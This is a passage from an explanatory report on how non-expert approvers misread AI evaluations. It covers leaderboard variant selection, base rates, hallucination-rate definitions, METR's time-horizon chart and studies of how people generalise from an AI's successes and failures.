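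A developer allowed to submit many variants privately can exploit this luck by publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. If all 27 had been identical, with margins like those above, the luckiest would have scored about 20 points too high. Real variants differ in quality, which increases the gain from choosing among them. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models in between. In their simulation, the gain from testing 20 variants was about 50 points.

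LMArena's operators disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. It puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the gain of about 100 points in an earlier version of the simulation depended entirely on how much variation was assumed. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

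The two sides are partly measuring different things. The operators are right that new votes will remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the part that comes from picking a variant Arena voters really prefer will remain. LMArena considers that part a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public replies skipped over the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the ones that score poorly. Neither side is neutral, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

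An Arena rank is more useful to an approver when the voters' preferences fit the job. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on an automated test modelled on the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little at other tasks. LMArena answers that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to real votes. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version at the top of the leaderboard matched the one available to customers.

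### What a score assumes about ability

Better tasks and honest leaderboards would still leave open what a score means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only when combined with a theory of what capability is. Most evaluations leave that theory unstated. Reporting an average, for example, assumes that every question is equally informative and that mistakes are random. But AI mistakes often aren't random. A model may fail a question in one wording and pass it in another, and benchmarks usually include only one wording.

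Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source models on eight kinds of language task, wording each question in several ways, and interpreted the results under four theories. The first and simplest is average accuracy. The second, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing and accounts for each question's difficulty. The third treats ability as a checklist of separate skills, and the fourth links the skills in a network so that weakness in one can explain weakness in another.

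The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order, but they could differ on a model's strengths. One model was equally accurate at sorting words into categories and spotting sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm because those questions were easier. The other two theories produced different results for social reasoning. The checklist could attribute poor film recommendations only to poor social reasoning. The network could also attribute them to a lack of world knowledge, so it gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning. A school district choosing a tutor that has to notice when a pupil is upset could reach opposite conclusions from the same answers, depending on which theory it used.

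Jo and Wilson propose an *Evaluation Card* to accompany published scores. It asks evaluators:

- what a higher score is supposed to mean
- whether the tasks draw on distinct skills
- which conditions, such as wording and settings, they varied and which they held fixed
- whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories

They also discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering shortcuts, which need only be simple and roughly track later performance. That view is reasonable for developers comparing this week's version with last week's, and the agreement between the first two rankings supports it. But it doesn't help an approver who uses the score to decide whether a system can do a particular job. The experiment is a modest demonstration on open models and short language tasks, so it shows that the choice of theory can matter, but not how often it would change a purchase.

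### Conclusions that a score can support

Benchmarks are cheaper than the alternatives. With an automatic grader, testers can run hundreds of tasks on a new model without recruiting anyone, whereas METR had to find maintainers and pay them by the hour. Because every model gets the same tasks, a buyer can compare products that no single organisation could afford to try out properly. METR itself says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

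Benchmarks also track progress. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The faulty tasks were in the benchmark throughout, so they can't easily explain a rise of 57 points. Contamination could explain some of it, although OpenAI found much less contamination on this benchmark than on its predecessor. An approver who rejected an AI programmer at the start of that period would have had good reason to reconsider by the end.

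A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach full marks. Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that only the hardest questions then distinguish one leading model from another. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI scores models on 41 private problems in that tier, so a single problem accounts for more than two percentage points.

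A high score on an uncontaminated test is good evidence of capability on similar tasks. Brand and Denain thought that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium bugs in Python programs without help. METR's later results show that "fix" here can only mean "pass the tests", which may be less than a customer wants.

A low score is weaker evidence of inability than it appears. Faulty tests, clumsy tools or a tight limit on attempts can all hide a capability, as happened with o3-mini's 11% and the old FrontierMath scores.

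A clear gap between two models' benchmark scores is good evidence that one is better at the tested tasks, if the same testers ran both with comparable tools and the gap is larger than the sampling error. A hospital comparing ten transcription tools could sensibly use a relevant benchmark to drop the weakest few. It should not use one to choose between the top two, or to predict how many of its own notes will need correcting.

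## How lay readers misread accuracy figures and capability charts

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct benchmark score, even when the questions are sound and no answers have leaked. This usually happens because the score doesn't measure what the reader wants to know.

An emergency call centre in an Ohio city of 900,000 people has added software that translates text messages sent to 911. The vendor advertises 55 languages. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe testing it with a Nepali speaker and an Arabic speaker. The software could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. It was meant to handle only formal standard Arabic, which people rarely use in texts. The staff who run the system are in a position close to that of a non-expert approver, and the vendor had given them no evaluation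 data. Court and colleagues warn that even a proper quality score can mislead newcomers, who may assume a high score means the most dangerous errors are gone.

### What "90% accurate" means for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people for a disease that 20 of them have. Its screening tool flags 90% of ill people (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of healthy people (its *specificity*). It therefore flags 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy people. Of the 116 people flagged, only 18 are ill, or about 16%. A manager who took "90% accurate" to mean that 90% of flagged patients are ill would overestimate the share almost sixfold.

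The manager has overlooked the *base rate*, the share of people who have the disease before anyone tests them. The table shows the same tool at three base rates.

| Ill people per 1,000 | People flagged | Flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 116 | 18 (16%) |
| 200 | 260 | 180 (69%) |
| 500 | 500 | 450 (90%) |

A vendor that tests its tool on equal numbers of ill and healthy people can truthfully report that 90% of the tool's flags were correct. When a hospital uses the same software for screening, where a much smaller share of people are ill, only 16% of the flags will be correct.

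Overall accuracy is an even worse guide here. The tool gives the right result for 900 of the 1,000 people, but a tool that cleared everyone without checking them would be right for 980.

Readers can also be too pessimistic about the 16%. A flag raises a patient's chance of being ill from 2% to 16%, and only 2 of the 884 people the tool clears are ill. A hospital may be happy to give all 116 flagged patients a cheap blood test, but if the next step is a biopsy, 98 healthy people will have one unnecessarily.

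### What a 59% hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A school superintendent could easily take this to mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

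The firm counts only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and the model guessed on 59% of those instead of declining to answer. The share of all questions depends on the model's accuracy. If that were 60%, to take an illustrative figure, the model would get 60 out of 100 questions right, answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly (59% of 40), and decline about 16. It would then give a false answer to about 24% of all questions, or about 28% of the 84 it answered.

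Ranking products by this rate can also put them in the wrong order for a buyer. A model that gets 95 questions out of 100 right and the other five wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, but gives only 5 false answers. A model that gets 20 right, 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 25%, but gives 20 false answers. An approver who wants few false answers should prefer the first model. The rate is more useful for judging whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly.

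### What volunteers do with a stated accuracy

An approver who understands an accuracy figure still has to decide whether it is high enough. Developers often summarise a detector's performance with an *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A burglar alarm with 95% precision and 77% recall scores 0.85, and so does one with 77% precision and 95% recall. The first misses 23% of burglaries, while 23% of the second one's alerts are false.

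Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, surveyed people about how acceptable they would find systems with different levels of precision and recall. The answers depended on what the system was for, and people did not weight false positives and false negatives equally, although the F1 score does. A hospital and a police force could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a score of 0.85 is good enough.

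*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether a model's stated accuracy changes what people do. Lay volunteers predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's predictions and then decided whether to change their own. Groups given a higher accuracy figure trusted the model more, but the effect shrank once they had seen how often the model was right. Approvers often have to decide before they can see how often a model is right, so the stated figure may influence them more than it did the volunteers.

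*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added a third number, the model's confidence in each prediction. According to the summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), stated confidence influenced whether volunteers believed an answer was correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

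In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy Affect Human Reliance on the System*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether explaining a system's accuracy with familiar analogies helps people decide when to follow its advice. They asked 281 people to predict the outcomes of loan applications with an AI system's advice, and showed some of them analogies. The analogies did not make people any better at following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A second study, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several fields, gave the same result. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suspect that people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own ability at the task. If so, explaining the system's accuracy more clearly would not correct that overestimate.

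An average also can't show which answers are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people could spot wrong answers from recent language models. They had 210 volunteers judge recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces on a person's instructions. Volunteers who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and told right from wrong no better than chance. When the AI described the piece it had chosen and expressed doubt about the wrong placements, volunteers accepted 36% of the wrong ones and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. But the researchers had added those doubts themselves, knowing which placements were wrong. Doubts based on the model's own uncertainty made people more hesitant without improving their decisions.

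In the same paper, the probabilities a model assigned to its own actions averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were correct. A buyer could easily mistake the 97% for an accuracy figure.

### How METR builds its time-horizon chart

A chart adds a trend, which can lead readers to extend the line. The best-known example in AI comes from METR, which compared benchmark results with maintainers' judgments. Since March 2025 it has plotted AI models by release date and *time horizon*, a measure of how long the tasks they can do would take a person. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments.

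METR produces each point in four steps:

1. Skilled programmers do the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable times for a task, an expert estimates one.
2. An AI agent tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
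4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 50%, whatever the value of β.

The horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the AI can complete in half of its attempts, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. In January 2026 one of the original paper's main authors published a list of misreadings on METR's website. The first is that the horizon is how long an AI can work by itself.

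A more serious mistake for an approver is to think that a model with a one-hour horizon can take over tasks of up to an hour. The author notes that some work is only worth automating at success rates above 98%. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the leading model's one-hour horizon fell to about 15 minutes at 80% success, which corresponds to a β of 1 in the formula. With the same β, it falls to about three minutes at 95% and 36 seconds at 99%. If the programming results carried over to answering parents, the hypothetical district office that needed 95% reliability before sending replies unread could hand over only tasks of up to about three minutes.

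The last of those figures is only extrapolated from the curve. The METR author says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, which METR does not have. Epoch AI points out that people fail too, and that those METR timed succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks, although many of their failures came from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise.

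The 50% is also an average over tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who could find out which tasks fell into each group would have a much more useful tool than they would expect from the 50% figure alone.

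The horizon also doesn't apply to work in general. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the METR author says horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, because an employee who already knows the project would be quicker.

Data from real workplaces also point to a large gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the projections from a different index of AI capability, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extending the chart to real jobs than against METR's own measurements.

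### How precise the points are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January list says its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Readers who compare two neighbouring points on the chart to decide which model is better are therefore relying mostly on noise.

Estimates for the same model can also change. When METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured from people doing them.

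*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) disclosed that a modelling mistake had inflated the horizons of recent models, and that fixing it cut them by up to 20%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the Opus 4.6 estimate from 12 hours to about 7.

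One of METR's checks showed that a model's headline number can fall when its record gets strictly better. The researchers altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% earlier. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. An approver who cares about reliability would prefer the altered model, even though it would appear lower on a chart of 50% horizons.

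In May 2026 METR added a notice that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. These measurement problems do not mean that progress was slow. In January Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

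### Whether the trend survives the criticism

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is beyond repair. He doubts that it measures ability at real work, partly because no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are closer to such work. He also criticizes METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR had about three successful timings per task, from people it recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On tasks from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. The error bars leave out this uncertainty because METR treated the human times as exact.

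These are good reasons to distrust the number of hours beside any one model. They cast less doubt on the trend, because an error that affects every task equally moves all the points up or down together. Witkin replies that the errors are probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves the most time. That would make growth look too fast, but the effect is limited because the chart covers such a wide range. If the longest tasks really take a tenth of the recorded time and the times for the shortest are correct, the range shrinks from about 10,000-fold to 1,000-fold, or from 13.3 doublings to 10. A doubling time of seven months then becomes roughly nine.

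A reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, is consistent with this. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite of what Witkin would expect. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did. Recent changes of pace are less certain than the long-run trend because they depend on long tasks, most of which METR did not time.

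Ability doesn't double each time the time horizon does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart.

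### What people drop when they share the chart

METR's web page explains the chart's limitations at length and addresses most of the misreadings above, but Witkin describes people endlessly reposting screenshots of the chart, which omit those explanations. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, notes that the original paper did not claim its findings held for tasks in general, but that social media posts about it did. None of the posts he saw mentioned the possibility that a result about software might not apply to other kinds of thinking.

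News reports also shorten the claim. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) correctly says that the chart concerns software development. It then tells readers that AI is getting "twice as good" about every seven months, when it was the length of the tasks that doubled.

Some of the loss began at METR. Witkin quotes its website summary, which proposed measuring AI by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". That phrase leaves out the 50%, so someone could repeat METR's words accurately and still mislead people. Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx, who later told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph".

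Critics and journalists picked these examples because they were bad, so the examples don't show how often caveats disappear. They also don't show whether any executive made a worse decision as a result. An experiment could test that by giving some approvers the chart alone and others the chart with its caveats, then asking both groups what they would let the system do.

In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The article mentions that people often misinterpreted the original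 chart, but itself says that the length of tasks models "could successfully complete" doubled every four months. The chart METR published in March 2025 showed that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

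## How people generalise from the successes and failures they have seen

Even an approver who reads every score and chart correctly learns only how a system did on certain tasks. A hospital manager who has seen a model summarise discharge letters well may have to decide whether it should also answer patients' questions about their medicines. If nobody has tested it on such questions, the manager has to guess from how well it summarised the letters. People tend to make these guesses the same way they would about a new colleague.

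### Why a better model can do worse in use

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the *human generalisation function* as how someone who has seen a model answer one question right or wrong judges its chances on another.

The makers of a benchmark choose its questions in advance, so a model that answers more of them correctly always scores higher. In ordinary use, people choose the tasks, and they choose ones they expect the model to do well. Accuracy in use is the share of the work they hand over that the model does correctly, so it depends on their choices as well as on the model. A better model gets more tasks right, but its successes may also persuade people to hand over tasks it gets wrong, which could lower its accuracy in use.

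Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every question in arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but none in single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user soon learns A's limits and gives it only arithmetic, but concludes from B's success with multivariable calculus that B can do all mathematics. The table shows the result if there are 100 questions of each kind.

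| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | not handed over | 100 wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | not handed over | 100 right |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

B also gives 100 more right answers than A, so whether it is the worse purchase depends on the consequences of errors. In the hypothetical district office, both models save 500 minutes if a clerk checks every answer. If the office sends the answers out unread, A saves 1,000 minutes and B loses 17,000.

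Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen with any two models where one is at least as good on every question, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. How often it happens depends on how people really generalise.

### What 18,972 judgments showed

Vafa and colleagues surveyed paid online participants, not approvers. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects including law, literature and logic.

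For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, volunteers did not change their estimates. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs that would change them. So people tend to generalise only between questions that seem related, and don't treat every success as a sign of general ability.

When beliefs did change, they changed in regular ways. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could distinguish pairs that changed people's minds from pairs that didn't about 81% of the time. The figure was 60% for predictions based only on whether the earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

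Some of the volunteers' inferences were reasonable but wrong. People who saw Meta's Llama 2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, which it got wrong. The same model solved one puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but gave the wrong answer when asked whether a stabbing or taking away a child's games was clearly immoral.

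Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well BERT's estimates of people's expectations matched the models' right and wrong answers. When misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and the much weaker Alpaca scored worst (0.466). When the weights reflected a user who needs 99% confidence before deploying a model, Alpaca (0.392) scored higher than GPT-4 (0.379). The paper concludes that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

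The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the 99% setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the scores mean that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. This small difference comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 giving fewer wrong answers. At the 90% setting, GPT-4 still had the best score.

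The models date from 2023, so the ranking is no guide to current products. The survey is more useful as evidence that people generalise in predictable ways, and that a model's abilities may not follow the same pattern.

### Human projection and the famous exam

Vafa and colleagues mapped where people generalise. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute the pattern to human projection, the assumption that difficulty for AI matches difficulty for people. In their model, a person's estimate of how difficult a task is for an AI is

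λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0 for someone who doesn't project at all to 1 for someone who projects completely.

The second part of the explanation is how people judge ability. Suppose strong students solve a hard problem 60% of the time and weak students 5%. A correct solution is then 12 times as likely from a strong student, so an examiner who was 50% confident that the student is strong should become 92% confident. If strong students solve an easy problem 99% of the time and weak students 90%, a correct solution is only 1.1 times as likely from a strong student. But a failure on the easy problem is ten times as likely from a weak student, so it is strong evidence that the student is weak.

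If difficulty for people makes no difference to an AI, a strong system might solve 90% of problems of any kind and a weak one 60%. The strong system is then 1.5 times as likely to solve the hard problem, so a correct solution should raise the examiner's confidence that the system is strong only from 50% to 60%. An examiner who projects human difficulty onto the AI will treat the solution as if a strong system were 12 times as likely to produce it.

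A pass in a famous exam is persuasive partly because everyone knows the exam is hard for people, and a person who passes it can almost certainly do many easier things that it doesn't test. A newly qualified doctor can count tablets and read a date of birth, because people learn those things long before they study medicine. An AI's exam result provides no such assurance. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that an early ChatGPT passed a business school's operations course but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". That mistake is old, but a hospital still can't infer from an exam pass that a model will copy dates correctly.

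### Expectations of ChatGPT on school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks that differed in difficulty for people and for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

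In the main experiment, 911 online volunteers tried ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They could earn more for accurate estimates. Their average estimate was 80%, almost exactly right. But they gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Its real accuracy was roughly the same at every level of difficulty, so the volunteers had little idea which answers to check.

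Volunteers then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one very easy or very hard problem, and revised their estimate for another hard problem. By the paper's estimates, a success on a hard problem raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Projection may not explain all 13 points, since a solved hard problem also resembles the hard problem the volunteers were making estimates for.

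### Why people adopt AI for everything or for nothing

A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux was closer to an approver's decision, although the participants were again online volunteers. They had to assign two kinds of mathematics problem, grade-school and high-school, to either people or an AI. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems but only 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best choice was therefore to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

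Someone who projects completely won't settle on that division. If they see the AI beat people on the high-school problems, they infer that it must be better at the grade-school ones too. If they first see it lose on the grade-school problems, they conclude that it can't be trusted with harder ones. One buyer can therefore use the system for everything while another rejects it, depending on which tasks each has seen.

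Dreyfuss and Raux prove a version of this using a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, in which someone keeps making the choice that is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results they see as well as their mistaken model allows. For someone who projects completely, splitting the work is never an equilibrium, but rejecting the AI always is, because a buyer who never uses it sees no results that could change a low opinion of it. If the technology improves, such a buyer adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

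Participants made 60 practice decisions, 30 for each kind of problem, and learned after each one whether the person or AI they had chosen succeeded. They then made a final choice covering ten more problems of each kind. For half the participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw the same AI presented as a "black box", with no human references in its description.

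| Final choice | Morgan | Black box | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% | 13.2 |
| AI for high-school problems only | 55% | 73% | 14.4 |
| People for everything, or AI for grade-school problems only | 11% | 12% | 10.1 or 8.9 |

After 60 decisions with feedback, a third of the people who worked with Morgan still delegated everything to it. General caution doesn't seem to explain the black box's effect on over-adoption. The black box did lower people's initial expectations of the AI, but general caution should have led more people to reject the AI, and the share who did barely changed. The effect also remained after the researchers accounted for initial expectations.

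These figures come from the second of two samples, which had only 117 people. In the first, which had 309, the black box also reduced over-adoption but did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants in the first sample had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so for the second they labelled the easier and harder problems by school level. The experiment changed the name, logo and wording together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

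The researchers chose success rates that would encourage over-adoption, and at those rates over-adoption was a small mistake. Using the AI for everything lost 1.2 expected successes out of 20, while using people for everything lost 4.3. With other success rates, using the AI for everything could easily be the worse choice.

### Two wrong answers about car seats

The third experiment tested how people react to strange mistakes. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a stored answer that staff have checked. Its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install it, or say which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

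Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, two users asked the same thing and got answers that other parents rated equally useless, but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable by human standards. The researchers recruited 905 current or expectant parents who resembled the site's users. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones that were either reasonable or unreasonable mistakes.

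Unreasonable mistakes reduced parents' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust 75% more. Afterwards, parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) had used it. Because so few people used it, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in beliefs.

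Dewey, a parenting chatbot, was highly accurate overall, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a bizarre mistake was no more a sign of poor quality than a reasonable one. A bizarre mistake may even do less harm, because a parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food notices at once. A hospital that rejects a tool after one absurd answer in a trial may choose another whose mistakes are just as common but harder to spot. The reaction to Dewey's mistakes resembles algorithm aversion, except that the kind of error also mattered.

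Projection also occurs outside mathematics and with a newer model than GPT-3.5. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the choices people made than to GPT-4o's.

### Does human difficulty predict AI difficulty?

Projection, or judging an AI by how people would do, is sensible if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call it a bias, since someone who knows little about an AI may have no better starting point. Projection misled people in the delegation experiment because the AI did equally well on problems people find easy and problems they find hard. A current model would probably solve almost all of those school problems, leaving few errors to misjudge. As models lose their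 odd weaknesses, what people find hard might become a better guide to the errors that remain.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this view. It tested how well 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered the same questions in their own fields, and rated how difficult each one was and how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment.

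The models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20%. The models did better on questions that the experts had rated easier or more feasible, but the models' own ratings had little connection with their accuracy. The experts' ratings were an even better guide to their own accuracy, which rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least feasible to about 80% on the most feasible.

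So human judgments of difficulty can predict where leading models will succeed, and in this case they predicted it better than the models' own judgments. But the people judging were specialists who had tried to answer the exact question, and three-quarters of them had doctorates. A hospital manager guessing how hard a billing task is for software has neither that expertise nor the experience of trying the task.

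Part of the link between experts' ratings and AI accuracy may also come from the form of the questions. Experts and models both did much worse when they had to give a number than when they could choose from a list, and the experts rated the numerical questions as harder and less feasible. Some experimental results may also be impossible for any person or model to predict from the information given. Both effects would make experts' ratings match AI accuracy even if people and models found different kinds of reasoning hard.

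Results from other tasks are mixed. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for 2,000 mathematics questions with the accuracy of 35 models and found a correlation of −0.52. Models tended to be less accurate on questions that people rated as harder, but the correlation was too weak to treat difficulty for people and difficulty for models as equivalent. METR's time-horizon chart relies on a similar link, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be weak among the shorter tasks.

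Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a weaker link between human and AI difficulty. They used results from thousands of open models to estimate how hard each question in six benchmarks was for AI, then compared this with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and other human measures. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps correlated with AI difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. Some of these measures, such as answer length, are poor indicators of what people find hard, which may partly explain the difference from SciPredict.

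An approver could easily misjudge which schoolwork questions an AI will mark badly. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results on AI systems that score pupils' short written answers. It found that disagreement among human markers on a question did not reliably predict a difference between AI and human scores. Human markers often disagree because the marking guide is vague, while the AI may make mistakes because of children's spelling. A school district that had teachers mark only the ambiguous questions could miss many of the AI's mistakes.

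These studies used different tasks, models and measures of difficulty, so they can't show whether the link has become stronger over time, but it clearly varies a lot between kinds of work. Projection is therefore a reasonable first guess in only some fields, and an approver usually can't tell which ones without testing the system.

Even with a strong link between people's expectations and a system's performance, an approver could predict only which tasks the system is likely to do better, not whether it does them well enough. A system might answer 90% of parents' simple emails correctly and 50% of the complicated ones, as people would expect, and still be too unreliable to answer even the simple ones without someone checking its replies.

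Before assuming that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, an approver can test it. A school superintendent could ask an experienced teacher to sort a sample of real tasks into easy and hard, then test the system on both. If it fails at some of the easy tasks, its success on the hard ones doesn't justify giving it the rest. The superintendent should then decide separately for each kind of task, as most participants who worked with the black box did.

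## Vendor claims and buyers who cannot check them

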